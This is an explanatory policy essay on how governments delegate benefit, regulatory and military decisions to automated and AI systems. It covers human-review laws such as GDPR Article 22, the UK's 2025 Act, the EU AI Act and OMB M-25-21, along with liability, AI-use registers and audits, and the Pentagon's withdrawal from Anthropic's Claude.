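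Records matter as much as staff. Allegheny's screeners could work around a faulty score because they still had the data behind it. Barcelona's analysts did much of their work themselves and may have been very good at it, but they left no account of how they chose candidates. A new analyst therefore couldn't learn the method from the files, and the agency couldn't reconstruct what the platform had been doing. If the vendor closed or raised its prices, the agency's staff, however skilled, would have very little idea of what they had to replace.

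Individual skill can also fade without the institution losing control, provided that somebody keeps the procedures, the raw data and enough people to relearn the job. Poland's job centres were fairly well placed to do without profiling when the government scrapped it in 2019. The tool had always needed a counsellor to conduct the interview, so the offices still had people whose job was to talk to the unemployed. If the software had collected the answers by itself for five years, the court could have made the same ruling, but the government would have had to hire counsellors before scrapping the tool.

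## Legal safeguards: human review, reasons, appeal and liability

Poland stopped using its profiling tool because an official outside the job centres had legal grounds to challenge it. Laws on automated decisions are meant to create such grounds in advance. Some give the person affected a right, typically to have a human review the case. Others require an institution to test its software, assess the risks or name a responsible official before using it. Governments have adopted many such rules since 2018, but several have relaxed or postponed them in the past two years.

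### When a score counts as a decision

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if the person explicitly consents, if a contract makes it necessary, or if a law authorises it. In the first two cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result. A law that authorises automation must contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 doesn't list them. A claimant's protection against a government department therefore depends heavily on what their legislature wrote.

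The word "solely" seems to let a department avoid the rule by having software produce a score and an official approve the result. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied her score. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated it, the agency gave her only a general outline, citing trade secrecy. SCHUFA also argued that only the bank had made a decision.

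The referring German court had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. The Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman would have had no effective protection, because the bank made the decision and only SCHUFA could explain the score.

On this reasoning, a public body can't escape Article 22 just by having an official sign the decision. Polish counsellors changed only 0.58% of their tool's results, so a court might well have treated the tool as the decision-maker, although the counsellors' influence over the answers would have complicated the case. The judgment sets no percentage, so a department whose officials overrule the software in a tenth of cases can't be sure whether Article 22 applies.

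In February 2025 the same court ruled on what people are entitled to learn about such a decision. A phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable account of the procedure and principles actually used, and that a mathematical formula would not be enough. Showing how different personal data would have changed the result might be acceptable. If the company claims trade secrecy, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

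### Britain moves the line

Britain kept a near copy of Article 22 after leaving the EU. This provision largely prohibited significant decisions made solely by automated means, according to Freshfields' *UK data reforms unpacked*. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it from 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards" and notes that the change isn't retroactive.

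An organisation may now automate most significant decisions if it tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, are still more tightly limited. They need either the person's explicit consent or both a legal or contractual basis and a substantial public interest.

The Act also clarifies that a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, so an official who signs without looking doesn't take the decision outside the safeguards. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a guide from London's local-government technology office and a law firm, interprets meaningful involvement as review that is timely, competent and "more than a token gesture". The test is much weaker for the intelligence services, where a decision falls outside the rules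 if the process gives a person the opportunity to accept, reject or influence it, apparently even if nobody does.

Ministers can also specify by regulation, with Parliament's approval, which kinds of human involvement count as meaningful. They could use this power to exclude rubber-stamping, but a later government could use it to declare a two-minute check sufficient. Thousands of people would then lose their right to human intervention without any change to the software. The data protection regulator's draft guidance may settle some ordinary cases. The consultation on it closed on 29 May 2026, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*.

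### Europe's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places more of the responsibility on institutions. Its "high-risk" category includes AI that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits. Under Article 14, the supplier must design such a system so that a person can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The public body must assign overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

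Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires a public body to assess how a high-risk AI system will affect fundamental rights before first using it. The body must state who might be harmed and how, who will oversee the system, and what it will do if something goes wrong. It must then notify the regulator. Under Article 86, a person can ask for an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. This right is broader than Article 22 of the GDPR because it applies even if an official makes the final decision.

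Most of this isn't in force yet. The EU amended the Act on 27 July 2026, and National Law Review reports that the high-risk duties for stand-alone systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that these systems include those governing access to essential services. Systems already in use get a further grace period, which under the original Act ran until August 2030 for those used by public authorities.

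It is less clear whether Article 86 already applies. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes a delay to most of the high-risk obligations in Chapter III, which contains the duties on oversight and rights assessments. Article 86 is in a later chapter, so a claimant could argue that the delay does not cover it. An agency could reply that no system legally counts as high-risk until the postponed classification rules take effect.

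### Rules that governments set for themselves

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, scales a federal department's duties to the harm its system could do. The department answers a questionnaire that places the system at one of four levels, from level I for brief, easily reversible effects to level IV for irreversible ones. The system may decide without direct human involvement at levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV. The department also needs a backup plan at those two higher levels in case the system becomes unavailable. A level IV system also needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

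This is a sensible way to concentrate effort, but departments score themselves. Under the published scoring method, a system with 55% of the maximum impact score falls into level III. If the department also reports safeguards that earn at least 80% of the available points, the tool reduces the impact score by 15%. The system then drops to level II, where a person no longer has to make the final decision.

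The White House budget office, OMB, set the American rules in memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025. They apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on rights or safety. OMB presumes that AI used to decide benefit claims or detect benefit fraud is high-impact. Unlike Article 22, the memorandum can apply even when a human oversees the decision, so an agency can't avoid it by adding a reviewer.

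An agency must test high-impact AI before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight, offer appeals and take feedback from the public. Somebody in the agency who didn't help develop the system must review the impact assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. If the AI doesn't meet these minimum practices, the agency must stop using it. The agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing, for example if meeting it would unacceptably impede critical operations, but must recertify the waiver every year and normally publish a summary. Small, short pilots are exempt. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply, and FedScoop reports that a few appear to have missed the deadline.

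Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, compare M-25-21 with the Biden administration memorandum it replaced, which Friedler helped write. They find surprising continuity, with agencies keeping most of their duties, including the duty to stop using non-compliant AI. But individuals lost two ways to act for themselves, because agencies no longer have to notify people harmed by a decision or let people opt out of AI-enabled decisions.

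M-25-21 also excludes software that follows only rules written by people, and the EU's AI Act largely does the same. Robodebt's averaging formula would probably have fallen outside both. The GDPR, the British Act and Canada's directive don't depend on how sophisticated the software is, so they are better suited to the rule-based systems that caused most of the known scandals.

### Australia after Robodebt

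The Australian government accepted all 56 of the Robodebt inquiry's recommendations, at least in principle. It promised to consider a legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them (iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*). It later assigned the Attorney-General to develop the framework (iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*), and the Attorney-General's Department was still consulting in September 2026.

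That month the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced her own bill. Her *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026) says the bill would require agencies to tell people about automation, let humans override the computer, and create a public register overseen by the Ombudsman. The government is unlikely to support it. The parliamentary tracker OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) lists it as before Parliament.

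Australian agencies need express legislative authority before a system may make an administrative decision under a statute, according to OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), a guide for officials who commission new laws. But Parliament can grant that authority faster than it creates safeguards. In August 2026 it passed a law on the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for about 774,000 people. The bill let the agency that runs the scheme automate the payment or rejection of claims and the approval of some support plans, and let the minister add other kinds of decision later, according to the Parliamentary Library's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026).

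HTI (2026), a technology policy institute at the University of Technology Sydney, objected that the bill as introduced lacked clear guardrails and weakened protections for human discretion and oversight. The government then added some safeguards. According to the Australian Government's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026), the agency must publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start, and someone independent of the agency must review the changes in 2029. Seven days is hardly enough time to get a bad system changed.

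The new debt rules are a clearer response to Robodebt. The Australian Government's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) says the agency must tell a participant that a debt exists and why, allow 28 days for a reply, and then explain any decision to recover the money. But the bill also turned some payments into debts if the recipient hadn't kept the required record, which the Ombudsman called potentially "a very blunt instrument". A late amendment lets people offer other evidence, though they will still have to find it themselves, as Robodebt's victims did.

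### What follows from a breach

| Rule | Who can invoke it | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The person affected, through a regulator or court | Orders and compensation, plus fines if national law allows them against public bodies |
| British rules of 2025 | The person affected, through the regulator or a court | Orders, compensation and fines |
| EU AI Act | Regulators, to whom anyone can complain | Orders to fix or withdraw the system, and fines in some countries |
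| Canada's directive | The Treasury Board and the department itself | Mostly internal management measures |
| M-25-21 | OMB and the agency's own officials | The agency must stop using the AI |
| NDIS law | Participants, for decisions open to appeal | A tribunal can change the decision |

The two rules that governments set for themselves require a lot of work before a system is used, but outsiders have little power to enforce them. The data protection laws give outsiders that power, but mostly after the software has made a decision. The EU's AI Act would come closest to combining advance checks with outside enforcement, so its postponement is a real loss.

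### One refused claim in two countries

Suppose software rejects a woman's disability benefit claim because it classifies her medical evidence as too weak, and no official looks at the claim. In Britain, the department first needs a legal basis for automating a decision that uses health data. It could probably cite the 1998 Act that allows computers to decide benefit claims, and argue that running the benefit serves a substantial public interest. It must then tell her the decision was automated, hear her objections and have a person intervene if she asks.

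Under the older protections of benefits law, she can also ask the department for written reasons and a reconsideration, and then appeal to a tribunal, which can replace the decision with its own. If the department ignores her data protection rights, she can complain to the regulator or sue for compensation. If an official was meaningfully involved in the original refusal, the new safeguards don't apply, but she can still appeal.

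In the United States, she would claim from the Social Security Administration. M-25-21 requires the agency to have tested the software and assessed its impact, and a named official to have accepted the risk. But she probably couldn't get a court to overturn the refusal just because the agency had skipped those steps. Her enforceable rights come from older law. The agency must explain an unfavourable disability decision in understandable language. She normally has 60 days to ask for reconsideration, and can then seek a hearing before an administrative law judge and eventually go to federal court.

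A claimant may never learn that AI was involved in her case, since M-25-21 no longer requires the agency to notify her. Carney raises the same problem in Australia in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2026): citizens have to discover the automation before they can challenge it as a flaw. A claimant can contest a wrong result without knowing its cause, but without knowing it she can't ask whether the same fault affected anyone else.

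In both countries, then, her strongest protection is an appeal system that predates AI. But like the tribunals that heard Robodebt appeals, it can correct her case while the faulty software stays in use.

### Whether human review makes bad systems respectable

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that prescribe human oversight. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some require officials to have discretion to overrule it, and some require their involvement to be meaningful. Green argues that all of these policies depend on an ability to oversee algorithms that people mostly lack. His argument fits much of the experimental evidence on how reviewers handle bad advice.

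Green thinks requiring human review can be worse than useless. A government can defend a faulty or controversial system by pointing to the official who checks it, so the requirement makes the system look legitimate without fixing it. When something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the official. A legislator who would never let software refuse benefits by itself might accept it if promised human review, even if that review catches very few errors.

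Green would instead require an agency to show, before adopting a system, that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review this case, and the agency would need democratic approval to go ahead. For a benefits office, the evidence might be a trial in which officials review old claims with planted errors. If they caught only 10% of the errors, the office couldn't count their review as a safeguard.

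None of the regimes above goes this far. M-25-21 requires agencies to test the AI and to train and assess the people who operate it, but not to prove in advance that their oversight catches errors. Article 27 of the AI Act requires a description of the oversight but no proof that it works. Amsterdam voluntarily did something close to the first stage when it tested Smart Check against its own caseworkers, and it dropped the system because of the result.

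The main difficulty with Green's proposal is that it requires proof for the software but not for the existing process. If caseworkers get 12% of claims wrong and the software gets 8% wrong, a long approval process leaves claimants with the less accurate option. Agencies should therefore have to measure both error rates. That would also make the software easier to justify, because agencies would only need to show that it makes fewer errors than the current process.

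Defenders of human review accept much of Green's evidence. Gaube and colleagues agree that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. But they argue that real-time review of single cases is only one layer of oversight. Developers can also watch for patterns across many decisions, and compliance officers can order changes when a system breaks the rules. On this view, laws should specify who does each job and what they can stop. This argument counters the claim that oversight can't work, but it doesn't resolve the complaint that some laws require a human without specifying that person's role or powers.

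Humans may also be involved in decisions for reasons other than accuracy. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Crootof, Kaminski and Price list several, including justifying a decision, respecting the dignity of the person affected and slowing a process down. A claimant who loses after explaining her illness to someone may at least feel that the state has heard her. That has value, but she still doesn't get the money, and an agency that keeps reviewers for the sake of dignity shouldn't also count them as a check on errors.

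### Whether existing law is enough

Coglianese and Lehr, in *Regulating by Robot* (2017), argue that American agencies can use machine learning within existing law, provided they use it responsibly. In their view, the constitutional limits on delegation needn't be an obstacle, because people choose the objective and the algorithm works more like a measuring instrument than an official with its own power. Due process needn't be an obstacle either. Courts weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of error, how much extra procedure would reduce it, and the cost to the government, so software that makes fewer mistakes at lower cost does well on that test.

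*Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (2019) argues similarly about reasons that an agency doesn't have to reveal every detail of a model, and can often justify using it by explaining the objective and the data and showing that it validated the model and ran it as intended. This is close to what judges expect when they review a regulation, but it is less satisfying for an individual claimant who wants to know why the software refused her rather than how well it performs on average.

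Robodebt partly supports their view, since income averaging was unlawful under Australian law without any special rule about algorithms. But the scheme ran for four years because officials hid the advice and nobody with enough power enforced the law. New rights might not have helped, but publishing the method and letting an auditor demand the legal advice might have.

The argument about delegation is also stronger for a model with a fixed, measurable objective than for an AI agent with a loose instruction. If an official tells an agent to reduce overpayments and the agent chooses whom to investigate, what to ask and when to stop a payment, the agent is harder to describe as a measuring instrument.

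### Liability when an AI agent acts for a public body

An AI agent can't own property or pay damages, so any liability has to fall on a person or an organisation. For formal decisions, it often falls on the public body. British law, for instance, lets a computer make a benefit decision only if an officer is responsible for the computer's operation. Private firms have also been held liable for their software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot misinformed him about fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

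The law is less certain when an AI agent does something that isn't clearly a decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian taxpayer relied on a computer-generated letter that appeared to waive part of his interest bill. The Federal Court held by two to one that the letter didn't bind the tax office, because no official had gone through the mental process of deciding to waive the interest. A statute can solve this by treating the computer's output as the agency's decision, but an agent may send hundreds of messages and take many small steps that no statute lists.

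Wrong official advice is especially hard to remedy in the United States. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a retired Navy welder lost six months of disability payments because he followed a government employee's outdated advice about how much he could earn. The Supreme Court held that the mistake couldn't entitle him to money that Congress hadn't authorised. The same rule would probably apply to a claimant misled by an agency's AI agent.

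Suing for damages is hard too. The Federal Tort Claims Act makes the American government liable for some negligence by its employees, but software isn't an employee, so the claimant would have to find a person who negligently installed or supervised the agent. The government could answer that choosing to use the agent was a policy judgement, which the Act protects.

It may also be hard to hold the supplier liable. From 9 December 2026, EU countries must apply a revised liability directive that treats software as a product. It covers injury, damaged property and destroyed data, but not purely financial loss, such as that from a refused benefit. A separate proposal would have made it easier to prove fault in AI cases, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

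*When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) sees essential gaps in liability for AI agents, especially for the companies that develop the models. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) proposes three legal changes to hold AI companies liable for what their systems do. *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (PYMNTS, 2026) calls the question "wide open" even for ordinary consumers.

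A legislature could settle much of this for public bodies by treating everything an agent does in its official role as the act of the body that uses it. The claimant would recover her loss from the body, which could then try to recover it from the supplier. The body is better able to do that than the claimant, who didn't choose the supplier and can't read the contract. But the amount taxpayers bear would still depend on the contract. If an agent's errors cost claimants $50 million in a year and the contract caps the supplier's liability at its $2 million fee, the supplier pays 4% and taxpayers pay the rest.

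## Government registers and audits: what has been delegated and whether rules are followed

A legislature can't decide who should pay for an AI agent's errors if it doesn't know which offices use one. Several governments now publish lists of their AI systems, and auditors have compared some of these lists with the systems departments were running. The lists show that governments use a lot of AI, but much less about how much authority it has or whether anyone checks it.

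### The American inventory

US federal agencies must list their uses of AI every year. The latest inventory, for 2025, contains 3,611. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the increase over 2024 at 69%, while GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts it at 105%. Both use the same 2025 total, but GovExec compares it with 1,757 uses in 2024, while Brookings' percentage implies about 2,130.

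Part of the 69% increase in disclosed government AI use is only better reporting. NASA listed 18 uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that NASA said it had changed what it reported and that its actual use hadn't changed much. Without NASA, the increase is about 51%. Of the uses for which agencies gave a stage, nearly 60% were pilots or hadn't reached the pilot stage.

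But the list does cover serious work. The Social Security Administration has 17 uses that support services and benefit payments, and the Justice Department has 170 for law enforcement.

Agencies rated 445 uses high-impact, the category for AI that is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects. That is 12.3% of the total, down from 16.5% in 2024, when the Biden administration's test also covered AI that "significantly influenced" an outcome. Agencies put another 110 uses in a new category for AI that the rules presume is high-impact but the agency decided was not. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent rebuild of the data, warns that a search for "high-impact" will wrongly include these uses. Counting them as high-impact would raise the share to 15.4%, so most of the apparent fall in high-impact AI could come from how agencies interpreted the definition.

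Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years and found 32 that had lost their high-risk label. These included nine law-enforcement uses at the Justice Department and software that triages threats at FBI field offices. In more than half the cases, the agency's reason was that the AI wasn't the principal basis for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter, who did the analysis, told FedScoop that this definition was "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, who worked on the Biden rules, thinks it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision process at all.

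Friedler's test is better for this purpose. Software that sorts threats may never be the principal basis for any decision, because an agent reads each report before deciding what to do about it. But the agent may never make a decision about a report that the software puts at the bottom of a long list. The agent has formal authority over every report but real authority only over those near the top.

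More than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required information about testing, impact assessments, monitoring or appeals. Agencies may have done this work without publishing the details. Friedler said she had much less confidence that Department of Veterans Affairs staff were taking care, because the department explained its safeguards less fully in 2025 than in 2024. FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* reports that several Justice Department agencies hadn't completed the required assessments but said they were in progress.

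Around the April 2026 deadline for meeting the minimum rules, several agencies added detail to their entries, and some removed the high-impact label. Removing the label may correct a mistake, but it also removes the duties attached to it, and the agency that decides is the one that would have to carry them out. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) has agencies report waivers separately, so the headline figure of 445 doesn't distinguish uses that comply with the rules from those an agency has excused.

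### What auditors found missing

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked an earlier round of inventories in 2023. Twenty agencies had reported about 1,200 uses of AI, and 15 of the 20 inventories had gaps or errors. GAO made 35 recommendations. NASA reported about 390 uses in that round, so its count went from 390 to 18 to 425 within a few years. Its actual use of AI is very unlikely to have fallen and risen that sharply. The White House has since issued fuller instructions, but some agencies still don't give each use a permanent number, which makes individual uses hard to track from year to year.

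Inventories can also overcount AI uses. GAO examined the two cybersecurity uses listed in the Department of Homeland Security's AI inventory, and officials admitted that one of them wasn't AI.

Britain requires fewer entries than the United States, but more detail in each. Since 2024, central departments have had to publish a transparency record for any algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions about the public or deals with the public directly. In *Use of AI in Government* (2025), the Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who examine public spending, complained that only 33 records existed in January 2025. More than a year earlier, the National Audit Office had found that over a third of the 87 public bodies it surveyed were using AI. Records published since the committee's report include DWP's description of its benefit-advances model. Even with some fields withheld, it gives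 more detail than a typical American entry, which is a row in a spreadsheet.

The Dutch algorithm register opened in December 2022. In *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations which AI systems they were using, and they reported 433. Only 5%, or about 22 systems, were in the public register. The organisations hadn't assessed the risks of more than half of the systems. For about a third of the systems in use, they didn't know whether they were working as hoped.

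The register grew quickly afterwards, to around a thousand entries in 2025. Many of these come from municipalities, and many are simple rule-based programs, which the American inventory leaves out. The totals are therefore almost useless for judging which government has delegated more.

The Court of Audit learned more by asking organisations directly than it could have from the register. In 2022 it had gone further, testing nine algorithms against basic requirements and finding that six failed. A register depends on departments knowing which systems they run and being willing to disclose them, so it needs an auditor who can inspect those systems directly.

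### Announcements and practice

Some of the most famous delegations have transferred little authority so far. In September 2025 the prime minister of Albania, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister for public procurement and promised tenders free of corruption. Diella had begun that year as an assistant on the government's website. The decree on the new cabinet made Rama responsible for creating and running it, so a person kept formal authority and could overrule it at any time. By the end of 2025 there was no public sign that it had awarded a contract. In December prosecutors put the director of the agency that developed Diella under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders that people, not Diella, had run.

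The United Arab Emirates has announced plans that go further. In April 2025 its cabinet approved an office that would use AI to track the effects of laws and propose changes, which the government expected to speed up lawmaking by as much as 70%. It also announced that an AI system would join the cabinet in 2026 as a non-voting adviser. Abu Dhabi, the largest emirate, plans to automate all government processes by 2027. Governments often miss such targets. The country's rulers can reject anything the software drafts, but the public can't, because the federal assembly is only advisory and voters choose just half of its members. If AI did shift real authority there, that authority would mostly move among people whom voters already couldn't remove.

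American agencies have started using AI on regulations. The Washington Post reported in July 2025 that the Department of Government Efficiency had built a tool to find rules that the law doesn't require, aiming to eliminate half of all federal regulations. The housing department had run it on more than 1,000 sections of its rules in under two weeks, and an employee there said it had misread the law several times. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to have Google's Gemini write first drafts of new rules, and that its top lawyer wanted "good enough" rules.

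Officials can rewrite a bad draft rule, the public can comment on it, and a court can strike down the final version if the agency's reasons are inadequate, as one did in a case about airbags. The court can do this without knowing who wrote the first draft. These safeguards are weaker if the agency also uses AI to summarise the comments and draft the replies, because the official who signs the rule may then have read neither the evidence nor the objections.

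Software can also tighten political control over an agency. The Administration for Children and Families, which funds welfare and childcare programmes, has two tools that look for grants and job descriptions that conflict with President Trump's orders against diversity programmes, according to FedScoop. Because no White House could read every grant by hand, a tool like this gives the president real authority, and the officials who once interpreted the orders lose some. A charity whose grant the tool flags by mistake has to find out why and persuade someone to look again.

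The delegation with the most direct effect on individuals is in Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans. Since January 2026, private companies have used AI to screen requests for certain treatments in six states, including Texas and Ohio. Only a licensed clinician can refuse a request, and the doctor who made it can resubmit it or appeal later if Medicare doesn't pay. But the companies earn a share of the spending they prevent, and a wrongful refusal counts as prevented spending unless somebody contests it, much as Robodebt's false debts counted as savings. A House of Representatives committee voted in September 2025 to cut off the scheme's funding, but the scheme still went ahead. Appeals correct only individual cases, so Medicare would also need to check a random sample of refusals.

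### Suppliers, contracts and the price of leaving

Whether an agency can correct its AI often depends on a company. Only about 1,600 entries in the American inventory identify who developed the system. Among these, agencies' own staff and contractors had roughly equal shares of the systems still in preparation, while contractors were involved in 72% of those in full operation. Brookings suggests that newer projects may rely more on agencies' own staff, or that agencies may be able to build a prototype but need a company to make it work at scale. In the second case, agencies would depend most on suppliers for the systems that affect the public.

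In August 2025 the US government agreed deals that gave agencies access to ChatGPT or Claude for $1 for a year. Switching to another supplier later can be expensive, because the agency has to move its data, test the replacement and retrain its staff. If switching would cost an office $3 million and it is about to sign for three more years, its current supplier can charge up to $1 million a year more than a rival before switching saves money. An agency can reduce the switching cost by securing the right to export its data in a usable form in the original contract. It also needs the logs of inputs, outputs and model versions, for appeals and to show a new supplier what the old system was doing.

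In 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget told agencies to make sure their AI contracts protect them against vendor lock-in. The advice is sensible, but it doesn't help an agency that gets a supplier's AI through another contractor, as the Pentagon did.

### How long it took the Pentagon to leave

The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, isn't in the inventory. The department used Anthropic's language model Claude, partly through Maven, a Palantir system that analyses intelligence data. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the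 company a risk to the military's supply chain.

| Date in 2026 | Days since the ban | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | 0 | Hegseth allows six months for a handover |
| Early March | About 7 | The military still uses Claude heavily, through Maven, in the war with Iran |
| 6 March | 7 | The department orders removal within 180 days |
| 2 September | 187 | The 180 days run out |
| 10 September | 195 | About 90% of the classified work has moved |
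| 5 October | 220 | The BBC reports that the Pentagon has stopped using Claude |

The six-month handover comes from Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026). Tangermann reported the continued use in Iran in *After Banning Anthropic From Military Use, Pentagon Still Relying Heavily on It*. The 90% is an estimate by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. Vincent, who interviewed him with other reporters, reported it in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). Prensa Libre carried the BBC's report as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

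The withdrawal therefore took a little over seven months and missed its deadline by about a month. That is quick for a large organisation at war, but the conditions were unusually good, and few benefits offices share them. The order came from the top, money was hardly a constraint, and several rival companies had models ready.

The change still disrupted people's work. WDEZ, an American radio station, reported that some staff went back to searching large datasets with Microsoft Excel, and that developers were frustrated at losing Anthropic's programming tool. An official called the change wasteful but said staff were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this". Michael says the transition has "been great" and that Maven's users like the newer ChatGPT better. He was in charge of the transition, so his praise is to be expected, but he also admitted that relying on a single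 model had been a mistake regardless of what happened with Anthropic.

For most of those seven months, the Pentagon also depended on the company it had declared a risk. In its lawsuit, Anthropic pointed out that the department was requiring the company to keep providing Claude while forbidding contractors to use it, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A supplier with less to lose might have stopped cooperating. A public body should therefore have the supplier agree in the original contract to help with an exit, because it will have little bargaining power after a dispute.

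The episode shows that a government can change AI suppliers, but it is much weaker evidence that a government can stop using AI, since nearly all the work moved to other companies' models.

### Who sets the limits

The government argues that elected leaders and the officials who answer to them should decide how the military uses its tools. AFPI, a think tank that supported the Pentagon in court, argues that a company can't embed itself in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". In his memorandum on the decision, Michael cited Anthropic's power to alter the model. He also wrote that an Anthropic executive had once questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which made him worry that the company might cause its software to stop working.

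Anthropic replied that the episode reflected a misunderstanding and that it has no remote "kill switch". It also argued that the government was punishing it for refusing a contract term and for its views on AI safety.

Two courts reached different results under different laws. On 27 August a federal judge in California struck down the wider measures, including the ban across all agencies and the order barring defence contractors from any business with Anthropic. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) calls the government's record of its reasons "slim". The ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude, as *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate exclusion under a 2018 law on procurement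 security.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the Washington opinions. The majority held that the law covers the risk that someone will manipulate a product so that it doesn't do what the customer wants, even without a bad motive, and that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version. The Pentagon could keep an old version, but the majority said it can't use AI systems "trapped in amber". In dissent, Judge Henderson read the law as aimed at sabotage and deception, not at a company that openly enforces its terms. She warned that the next supplier would also have to agree or be treated as a national security threat.

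The majority is right about dependence, but its argument applies to every supplier that retrains its models. Replacing Claude with ChatGPT and Grok means two other companies shape the military's software. Using several models helps more than choosing a compliant company, because the Pentagon can drop one model without stopping work.

Neither outcome gives the public much say over surveillance or autonomous weapons. If the company wins, a contract sets the limits, and another company may sign a looser one. If the government wins, officials can do whatever existing law allows. Congress could settle both questions by statute, which would make either side's terms less important.

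On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In May, the government was defending the label in court while also looking for a way to use Mythos, Anthropic's most powerful model at the time, against cyber threats, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

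### What a register can't show

One official told Vincent that they paid for a personal Claude account and used it at home, where they could do as much in 20 minutes as in four hours on government systems. This was in September, while the Pentagon was removing Claude from its own networks. Another official had told staff not to bring in any work they hadn't run through AI at least once. Neither practice would appear in a register, though both could influence what a department decides.

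Approved chatbot use is nearly as hard to see. American agencies report common commercial AI tools together, separately from individual uses. A White House official said in April 2026 that more than three-quarters of the largest agencies had given at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees. A single entry can therefore cover 10,000 people, including some who use the chatbot to correct spelling and others who ask it whether to approve a claim.

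AI agents will make a list of uses even less informative. A register entry for an agent would need to list what it may do without human approval, such as stopping a payment, as well as what it is for. *Governing with agentic AI* (2026) is by a new working group of officials from several governments at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The group thinks agents could be very valuable to public services, but that the technology is developing faster than the arrangements for governing it. It has only begun its work and has not yet proposed any rules.

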